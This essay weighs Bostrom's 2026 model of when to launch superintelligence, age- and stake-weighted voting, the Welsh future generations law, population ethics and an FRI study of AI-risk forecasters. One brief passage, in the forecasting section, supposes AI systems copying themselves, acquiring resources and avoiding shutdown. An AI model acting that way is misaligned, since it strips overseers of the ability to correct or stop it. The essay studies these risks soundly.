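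In his foreword to the World Bank's report, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, advises developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. This is understandable advice for a government with few experts and urgent problems. But at a 1% risk of extinction, people in low-income countries would have an expected loss about ten times their expected gain from the model, while people in high-income countries would expect to gain about four times as much as they would lose. If poorer countries stayed out of the discussion, they would leave it to the people with the best reason to take the risk. Gill's advice makes more sense if the risk is below about 0.1%, because even people in low-income countries would then expect to gain more than they would lose.

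## Does everyone lose the same in extinction? Bostrom's 2026 model

Each of the hundred voters lost the same amount, 100, if the model killed everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead counts years of life lost in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), so a 20-year-old loses far more than a 90-year-old. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of advanced AI a serious subject. The 2026 paper surprised many of his readers by finding that even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

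The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people, in this case people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and nearly all the rest will die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

### Forty years against 1,400

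In the simplest version of the model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. (Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.) If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate a person can expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If the launch goes wrong, which happens with probability *p*, everyone dies at once. Launching now therefore gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

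(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 years, up from 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be two thirds.

Bostrom has said that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who claim that any serious AI risk must shorten our life expectancy. The model works as a reply to them, since even a one-in-three risk is enormous. He also denies that the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out too much.

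### What waiting changes

The choice isn't really between now and never. Safety research may reduce the danger each year, but people go on dying while they wait for it. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate in the model (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Rearranging Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

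(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + *r*)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone who starts from 50% should wait 9.4 years. Someone who starts from 5% or less has no reason to wait.

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are usually also short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reuses this condition and points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

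Discounting, which means caring less about years further in the future, makes people more cautious. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the threshold for launching now instead of never drops from 97% to 44%. Even this modest discount rate removes most of the value of living for centuries. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the threshold rises to about 72%.

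People may also value each additional year less the more years they already expect. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining life and dying immediately. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if the value of additional years diminishes moderately.

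In more elaborate versions, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down again. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Ten years left or sixty

The launch date that is best for the average person won't suit everyone. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails, often more to gain if it succeeds, and less time to wait for better odds.

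He works out the average case, but the same formulas can compare a person who expects to live 10 more years with one who expects 60. These are the highest risks at which each would do better with a launch now than with none:

| If superintelligence succeeds | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 76% | 44% | 34% |
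| Everyone gets 20 extra years | 67% | 33% | 25% |

If everyone can expect 1,400 years, age hardly matters, because 10 and 60 years are both tiny by comparison. Age matters much more when the gain is smaller or further discounted.

Age also greatly affects the best time to launch, even with the full 1,400 years and no discounting. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The person with 10 years left should launch when the risk reaches 48%, after about four months. The person with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%, which takes 12.7 years. By then, the first person would have a 72% chance of having died.

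The model probably understates this disagreement. In it, the person with 60 years left has a 1-in-60 chance of dying every year, starting immediately, but a healthy young adult's real risk over the next decade is far lower. That person would therefore lose even less by waiting.

These differences determine how many votes each person would get under the proportionality principle. With the same 50% starting risk, their stakes in expected years of life would be:

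| | 10 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Years lost if everyone dies today | 10 | 60 |
| Launch now or never, success brings 1,400 years | 690 for launching | 640 for launching |
| Launch now or never, success brings 20 extra years | 5 for launching | 20 against |
| Launch in four months or in 12.7 years | 353 for sooner | 276 for later |

If votes were proportional to the years each person would lose, the younger one would have six times as many votes. But in the vote on timing, where they disagree about a long life for both of them, the person with 10 years left has more at stake and would win.

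### Who gets the extra years

Bostrom's claim about poor people differs from the earlier estimates, in which people in low-income countries had the least reason to accept a risk of extinction. This is because poor countries got a tiny share of AI's gains in those estimates, while everyone gets 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's model.

Bostrom considers whether poor countries' younger populations might offset their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average *remaining* years is much smaller because people in poor countries are younger, but there is still a gap. So the poor can probably still expect to die sooner, which would give a prioritarian a further reason to launch early.

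This argument fails if the poor don't get the treatment. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by four or five hours, and the acceptable risk would fall to about one in 80,000.

A less extreme case is more worrying for weighted voting. Suppose 10 people out of 100 would get 1,400 years, the other 90 would keep their present 40, and the launch carries a 10% risk of extinction. Each of the 10 has 1,220 expected years to gain, and each of the 90 has 4 to lose. The launch would lose by 90 to 10 if each person had one vote, but it would win by 12,200 to 360 if votes were weighted by net stake. It would keep winning the weighted vote until the risk reached 77%, although most people would be risking their lives for no gain. Bostrom acknowledges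 that some countries and people may gain more than others, but leaves the question outside the paper's scope.

### When is a short life a misfortune?

Prioritarians need to know who is worse off, and that might depend partly on the length of a person's life. Bostrom considers four ways to count it.

If the worst off are the people with the fewest *remaining years*, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier. If the worst off are the people who have had the fewest *years already*, the young get extra weight, which pulls toward a later date. Bostrom finds the second measure implausible. He imagines a single dose of a treatment that would let either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old live to 50. Without it, each will die at 30. Counting years already lived would favor the 10-year-old, but he thinks their claims are about equal, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger.

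Counting *total years*, from birth to death, would treat these two the same. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest expected totals, because centenarians have already lived longer than that and the young can expect decades of medical progress. Since far more people are well under 80 than well over it, this measure gives the young less weight on the whole and again favors an earlier launch. Bostrom is less sure about poor countries, where many people die as infants.

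The remaining possibility, the "full cup" view, has the opposite effect. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. The young then have a great deal to lose from a failed launch, while the old have already had their share, and nobody gains much from extra centuries of life. The best launch date would therefore be significantly later, although a better quality of life would still be a reason to launch eventually.

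Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence of how they would value another thousand years.

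Using the full cup view to set votes has an ugly consequence. If only years up to 70 counted, a healthy 75-year-old would have nothing at stake in extinction, so they would get no vote on it under the proportionality principle.

### Everyone loses everything

Someone who thinks extinction stakes are equal can object that life-years are the wrong measure, because a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who die in the same catastrophe each lose all the life they have left. They can add that the two lives have equal worth, as the law recognizes in treating the murder of an old person as no less a murder.

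But people of equal worth can still lose different amounts. We can think two lives equally valuable and still save the younger person when we can save only one. Health economists regularly count years of life when they compare treatments, without assuming that old people are worth less. Equal worth is a better reason to give people equal votes regardless of their stakes, as defenders of equal influence want, than to think their stakes are equal.

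The six-to-one ratio also depends on how we value the years lost. A 3% discount reduces it to 2.8 to one. If we instead measure each loss with the square-root curve that illustrated the prioritarian theorem, the ratio is about 2.4 to one. The stakes are still unequal in both cases, but much less so than if we only count years.

A more promising argument is that people also lose things that don't depend on how long they have left. An ordinary death leaves behind children, friends, unfinished work and a world in which some of what the person cared about continues, whereas extinction does not. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how these dangers affect people's patience, similarly argues that having children can partly make up for people's own mortality but not for human extinction.

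Suppose these further losses were as bad for each person as losing 200 years of life. The person with 10 years left would then lose 210 and the person with 60 would lose 260, a ratio of only 1.24. The 200 is invented, but any large loss that was the same for everyone would also bring the ratio close to 1. The loss may not be the same for everyone, though, because some people care intensely about what happens after they die and others hardly at all. The principle doesn't give people more influence for having strong opinions. Anyone who holds that the stakes are equal has to hold that everyone loses the human future, whether or not they mind.

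Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised the same omission in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that quality-adjusted years of life capture neither wish. On families, Bostrom answers that a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might accept an earlier one for hers, so the effects roughly cancel.

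That seems fair for relatives who are all alive. It doesn't work for the wish that humanity should continue, because nothing pulls the other way. Bostrom replied that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he had set aside. (The interests of people not yet born are a further question.)

Even a modest concern for the future would change the results. Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, for a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish choice leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen from about 19% to about 6%. In every case the commenter tried, the wait came to at least four years. (The same person found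 an error in the published waiting times. With a 95% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, the best wait is 31 years, where the paper has 14.)

The model also gives the end of humanity no weight beyond the deaths it involves. A commenter noticed that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on life expectancy as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it would leave survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to go ahead. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to treat extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

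### One operation on eight billion patients

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years and counts Bostrom among his main influences, calls the policy of speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He complains that Bostrom has given himself a way to disown the conclusions of his own paper, by saying they merely follow from a person-affecting view. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to study that view first.

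Häggström also thinks the model has little to do with what people want. He expects that the average person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Bostrom grants that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests, partly because they disagree about the facts, care about others or misjudge what is good for them. Häggström anticipates the idea that people are confused about their true preferences. He calls acting on it paternalism, which he can't support when it carries a 95% chance of killing everyone.

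Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would give each person one vote, however many years they had left.

Bostrom had answered similar complaints on the forum. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a better view. As for who decides, he said a person can study the best time for superintelligence without claiming the right to set it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds and leave the choice to the patient.

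This is a good defense of the analysis, but the comparison with surgery obscures the hardest part of the problem. A patient chooses surgery only for themselves, while a launch affects about eight billion people at once. Their best launch dates may be years or decades apart, so one launch can't suit them all, and a failed launch would also kill people who would have refused it. The paper's model can estimate the best date for each person, but it doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

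Bostrom cautions that nobody can simply choose the date, and that a badly designed pause could push AI work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

He also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Commenters worried that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that could happen, a person with 10 years left could lose much more than 10 years, because life-extending technology could also prolong terrible lives.

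### Votes for years of life

Some reformers would give younger people more votes because they will live longer with the results. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested, as an example, that voters under 28 might have six votes each, with the number falling in steps to one at age 68. That six-to-one ratio happens to match the ratio between 60 remaining years of life and 10.

Supporters can answer the charge of inequality by noting that everybody ages. Each person would have six votes when young and one when old, so people who lived equally long would have the same total over their lives. This makes sense for elections that recur every few years, but a vote on launching superintelligence might happen only once, and someone who was 75 at the time would never have had six votes on it.

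Age is also only a rough guide to remaining years. A rule based on life expectancy itself would usually give a rich person more votes than a poor person of the same age, and would leave a 20-year-old with terminal cancer almost none. Losing most of your vote after a diagnosis would carry a stigma that an age limit for children doesn't, because it would show you that the public had begun to discount your life.

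This matters largely because remaining years are often a poor measure of what people have at stake. They measure the stakes exactly when a decision brings only a risk of extinction, but then everyone votes no, so the weights make no difference. They are a fairly good measure if success would add only 20 years, in which case the person with 60 years left has four times as much at stake as the person with 10.

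Weighting votes by remaining years can be badly wrong if success would bring 1,400 years of life. Suppose again that the starting risk is 50%, and that most voters can be sorted by how long they want to wait. With equal votes, the median voter's preferred date wins, which is 9.4 years away if that voter has 40 years left. If the launch came one year earlier, a person with 10 years left would gain about 34 expected years of life, and a person with 60 years left would lose about 10. On that question, weighting votes by stakes would give the person with 10 years left more than three times as many votes as the person with 60, while weighting them by remaining years would give the person with 60 six times as many as the person with 10.

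An official who wanted to weight votes by age would therefore first have to decide how much longer superintelligence would let people live, and whether everyone would benefit. Voters would probably disagree about both, and their answers would strongly influence how they voted.

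## People not yet born: the Welsh future generations law

Bostrom's calculation and the vote among a hundred people on building a stronger model both covered only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, who could far outnumber us. Wales was the first country to pass a law dedicated to the interests of people not yet born. The law gives them no votes, though, and it protects people whom everyone expects to exist.

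### What the law requires

The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires every public body to publish objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals include a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language. In pursuing the goals, a body must try to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, consider how preventing problems could help, and involve the public.

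The duties now cover 55 bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The original list in the Act includes the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the national museum. It includes no private companies, so the Act puts no duty on a company that builds AI.

Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, whose job is to guard future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can give advice, review how well a public body is protecting that ability, demand information for the review and make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it judges that it has a good reason not to, or decides on an alternative. It must publish its response and explain any refusal. The commissioner can't overturn decisions already made or intervene in planning decisions,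 according to the office's *Meet the Commissioner*.

Derek Walker, the second commissioner, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the review is "not a strong power" but is the strongest he has. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) records that commissioners had used it only twice by March 2026, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. The office's website now lists a further review, Project Ynni, for 2026. One witness told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

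The committee found good practice in some areas, but slow and mixed progress overall. Audit Wales, which audits most of the Welsh public sector, had found in 2025 that some bodies gave the Act little or no explicit consideration and that it was not producing the system-wide change its makers intended. The Act gives nobody legally enforceable rights against public bodies, and the Welsh Government says this was a deliberate choice. Attempts to use the Act to challenge planning decisions on fast food outlets failed.

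The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Two researchers warned the committee about giving a commissioner too much power. Israel had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, but the post ended after one term. People not yet born can't defend a commissioner, who therefore keeps only as much power as living politicians will tolerate.

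The commissioner's office has mostly asked how people will live with AI. On an older page of the commissioner's website, the office asks what losing around 35% of UK jobs to robots, AI or computers would mean for readers' children and grandchildren. Its strategy for 2023 to 2030, *Cymru Can*, includes AI as an area of focus and stresses human rights, social well-being and fairness. The office has also published a statement headed *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. The Welsh Government accepts at least the general principle, since an assessment of its *AI plan for Wales* concludes that the Act requires every decision on developing or adopting AI to consider future generations.

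Walker has also asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future, modelled on a Finnish committee that dates from 1993, to examine the long-term effects of bills and spending. According to the commissioner's *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), parliaments in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya already use similar methods to explore the implications of AI. Such a committee could question a minister about extinction risk, but under the proposal it would have no vote on behalf of people not yet born.

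### The children Wales expects

Walker (2026) writes in *A Warning from the Future* that politicians in the Senedd represent 3,187,000 constituents and also the 328,000 children who will be born in Wales by 2050. The commissioner's *Future generations don’t have a vote*, published a few months earlier, gave a figure of about 360,000 over the next 20 years. Both forecasts are in the hundreds of thousands, and today's decisions will affect the air these children breathe and the debts they inherit.

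The annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imagined ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks today's adults for their difficult decisions and tells them, "you made life better for me".

Taken literally, this is probably false. Ameerah would be born around 2040, and only if her parents met and conceived her at a particular time. Fifteen years of different transport, housing and job policies would change who met whom, and even a month's delay in conception would lead to a different child. If Wales made worse decisions, most of its ten-year-olds in 2050 would therefore be other children, with dirtier air but lives still well worth living. They couldn't complain that better policies would have improved their lives, because under those policies they would never have existed.

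This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Few people conclude from it that pollution is harmless. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. On this view, we can compare the children of 2050 under one policy with those under another, even if they are different children. The Welsh Act fits this view well because it refers to "future generations" rather than particular people.

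But the Act's way around the non-identity problem doesn't help with extinction, because the comparison works only if somebody is ten years old in Wales in 2050. If humanity were extinct by then, there would be no children with worse lives to compare with the children who would have had better ones.

### Is never existing a loss?

We measure a person's stake by comparing how well off they would be under two options, which is difficult when they would exist under only one. If we treat never existing as zero, a person who would have had a life worth 100 has 100 at stake. If we say that a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing at all, we have nothing to subtract, so the person has no stake.

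The main argument against counting never being born as a loss is that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. If it were better for Ameerah, then never existing would have been worse for her, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The argument doesn't apply to people who die in a catastrophe, because they existed and lost their lives.

The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the first of these steps. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person's good. Ameerah's angel could prefer that she exist, and in that sense existing could be better for her. It doesn't follow that she would have been worse off if she had never existed. This seems plausible, but it doesn't obviously give her a vote, because in the world without her, still nobody has lost anything.

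Extinction might also be bad without being bad for any particular person. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, includes several views on whether this is possible. Suppose that if ten islanders have children as usual, ninety more people will live on the island later and everybody's life will be worth 60. If they instead have no children and spend everything on themselves, their lives will be worth 70 and nobody will come after them. Nobody dies early in either case.

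| View | What it adds up or compares | Have children | Have none | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | everyone's well-being | 6,000 | 700 | have children |
| Average | average well-being | 60 | 70 | have none |
| Person-affecting | well-being of the ten already alive | 600 | 700 | have none |
| Critical level of 50 | each person's well-being above 50 | 1,000 | 200 | have children |

Each view has a well-known problem. On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, though the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we should accept it. On the average view, adding a happy person makes things worse if everyone else is happier. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but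 pain, since that child doesn't exist yet either. A critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, but somebody has to choose the level, and in this example any level above about 59 reverses the answer.

The total view implies that a world with the ninety missing people would be better, which is a reason for the islanders to have children. But even the total view doesn't imply that never existing would be a loss to *them*, and the proportionality principle gives them votes only if it would be.

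Officials who built that claim into voting weights would also rely on a disputed theory. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Only some of those would hold the total view. The paper also cites surveys in which the public's support for adding future people depended on the context. Angell and Huseby's objection to weights that assume a theory of justice would be stronger here, because the theory would decide who most of the voters were.

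### A vote that chooses its own voters

The all-affected principle has a related problem with the unborn. Tännsjö discusses how the principle applies to future generations in a paper that Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite. Suppose six islanders vote to have no children and four vote to have them, and a trustee would have cast ninety votes for having children on behalf of the people who might live later.

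If the islanders have no children, the ninety never exist. The decision then affected only the ten people who voted, and they approved it by 6 to 4. If the islanders do have children, the decision affected a hundred people, and the correct count was 94 to 6 in favor of having children. So whichever option they choose, they can say afterwards that a majority of the people affected supported it.

Goodin noticed a more general version of this circularity. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, but we have to choose the voters before we know the outcome. This is one reason he would include everyone whose interests might be affected. On the island, his rule would let in the ninety. A rule that included only people who will exist whatever happens would leave the ten. The choice between these rules settles the result, so it is hardly a neutral first step.

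Welsh health boards and councils can mostly ignore the problem, because no plausible decision of theirs will determine whether there are any children in 2050. A vote on a risk of human extinction could determine that, so voters can't avoid the problem.

### Eight billion against a trillion

Including everyone who might exist would also leave the living with very little power. In Wales, if each of Walker's 328,000 future children had one vote alongside the present constituents, they would have only about 9% of the total. At that rate of births, the vote would have to include everyone born in the next 230 years or so for the unborn to outnumber the living. Worldwide, with about 130 million births a year, including the next 62 years of births would be enough.

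Humanity could last much longer than that. If a trillion people are still to come and each has as much at stake as one of us, the eight billion people now alive would have

8 / (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

of the votes. Discounting for uncertainty doesn't solve this. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the trillion would ever live could count them as ten billion, which would still leave the living with a minority of 44%.

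A trillion is also a low figure in this literature. Cremer and Kemp, who are critical of such estimates, report an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. The living would then have less than one vote in a million. Bostrom's estimates go up to 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if our descendants settle much of the universe. In either case the living would have almost no say, and their exact share would depend on guesses about space travel and computing.

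A trillion future people would be 125 for each person now alive, so in the earlier example of a decision about AI, 12,500 possible people would join the hundred voters. If each possible person would lose 100 by never existing and gain nothing from the model, total expected gains would outweigh total expected losses only if the risk were below about one in 4,800, rather than about 2.5%.

### Which way would they vote?

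That result depends on assuming that future people have nothing to gain from AI. If each of them would gain 4 from a stronger model, as the professionals among the hundred voters did, they would favor building it at any risk below about 3.8%, so at a risk of 1% the vote would be overwhelmingly in favor. A trustee with more than 99% of the votes would therefore reject or approve the same model depending on a guess about what it would be worth to people centuries from now.

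Some philosophers think it would be worth a great deal. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without much new technology would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, but a trustee who did agree would want somebody to build advanced AI eventually.

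The same trustee might want AI but still vote against building it now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if the future could be large enough, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 conclusion for people now alive, who can't wait that long, is nearly the reverse. A person with ten years left, for example, would want AI quickly.

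A trustee would also have no single group of future people to represent. Some possible people, such as simulated minds, would exist only if somebody built very advanced AI. Others would exist only if nobody did, because a technology that changed how long people live and whether they have children would also change who was born. If never existing is a loss, both groups have their existence at stake, and they need opposite outcomes.

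### Trustees, limits and reasons

One way to avoid swamping is to give a trustee a fixed share of the votes, however many future people there might be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept trustees for people unable to represent themselves, and would choose whoever is most likely to judge those people's interests correctly. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill propose a legislative chamber devoted to future generations, as well as citizens' assemblies on the future, government research bodies and assessments of how laws will affect posterity.

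A fixed share works much like a supermajority rule. If a trustee with 20% of the votes always opposes building a dangerous model, a proposal to build one passes only if more than 62.5% of the votes cast by the living support it. If the trustee favors building, just over 37.5% is enough. The size of the share is arbitrary, because a proportional share would let future people swamp the living again. Future people also can't dismiss a bad trustee. In Wales, ministers both appoint and fund the commissioner who is supposed to challenge them. The Senedd committee wants to move both powers to the Senedd, but living people would still choose who represents the unborn.

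Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer to make the whole electorate trustees for future generations. For children, they considered a narrower group of trustees, such as parents, but thought that parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. They think the case for including everyone is even stronger for future generations, because most people have or may have descendants. They also think that designing institutions on the assumption that childless older people don't care about the future would be insulting and might make them care less.

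Representing a very large future through the living brings the proportionality principle close to one person, one vote, even though the living have very unequal stakes of their own. At a 1% risk, an investor among the hundred voters had a net stake of 18.8 and a bystander had 1.99, a ratio of more than nine to one. If each also held 125 votes in trust, one for each possible person's expected loss, they would have 143.8 and 126.99 votes, a ratio of 1.13 to one.

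But an investor who votes selfishly would then cast 125 votes for building on behalf of people who, on these assumptions, would be worse off if it went ahead. Each voter has only one ballot, so the votes held in trust always go the same way as the voter's own. Spreading the trusteeship makes the weights more equal, but it doesn't make anyone take the future into account.

A third possibility is to limit what the living may decide, just as constitutions stop majorities from abolishing basic rights. Italy amended its constitution in 2022 to include fairness between generations, and now requires assessments of how legislation would affect different generations. A limit on extinction risk would have to be stricter. It could, for example, ban building any model that carried more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Nobody would need to count future people or guess their votes. The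 best argument for such a limit is that extinction is permanent, while a later generation can reverse a decision to wait. The limit's weakness is that somebody would still have to estimate the risk and enforce the limit, and living voters could repeal it.

Under the least ambitious answer, future people get no votes, but their possible lives are a reason for living voters to be careful. Nobody has to believe that never existing is a loss, since voters can think that a future with people in it would be better. This answer also avoids the circularity, because the electorate is the same whatever the voters decide. It seems the easiest position to defend for a vote on extinction, perhaps combined with a limit on the risk.

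Even modest concern for future people could change how someone votes. At a 1% risk, a professional would turn against the model if they gave each possible person's expected loss 2.4% of the weight they gave their own, again assuming that future people gain nothing from the model. An investor would need to give it about 15%. But nothing would require voters to give future people any weight, and some Welsh public bodies barely considered future generations even when the law required them to.

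## Disagreement about the probability: a study of AI forecasters

Setting a limit on extinction risk would require estimating the risk, and so would weighting votes by people's stakes in it. The hundred voters were told the probability, but real people who have studied the question give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. One of the most thorough attempts to bring those estimates closer together barely changed them.

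### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study. Eleven of the participants were skeptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical events a year or two ahead. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. FRI began recruiting them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

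All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, such as one with fewer than a million people alive. At the start, the median estimate was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the opposing group in which the two tried to summarize each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could do this well. Even the small shift in estimates owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so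 because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

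FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might narrow the gap and whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, so postponing a vote until 2030 in the hope of agreement would probably achieve little.

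The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the skeptics gave 30%. Many skeptics found their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions. These two groups started from different beliefs about how the world works, so the theorem doesn't imply that either was irrational or that another eight weeks would have helped.

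FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, covers a less extreme event, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. By 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

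That same June, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reported that 272 AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is ten times FRI's figure for rapid progress, over a similar period. The two surveys had different respondents, and the Queensland survey may well have counted smaller disasters as "catastrophic". Somebody choosing a number for official use could still cite either.

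Individual estimates vary as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In a poll covered by *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), about two-thirds of Americans saw at least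 a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Converting "meaningful" or "moderate" into a voting weight would require guessing.

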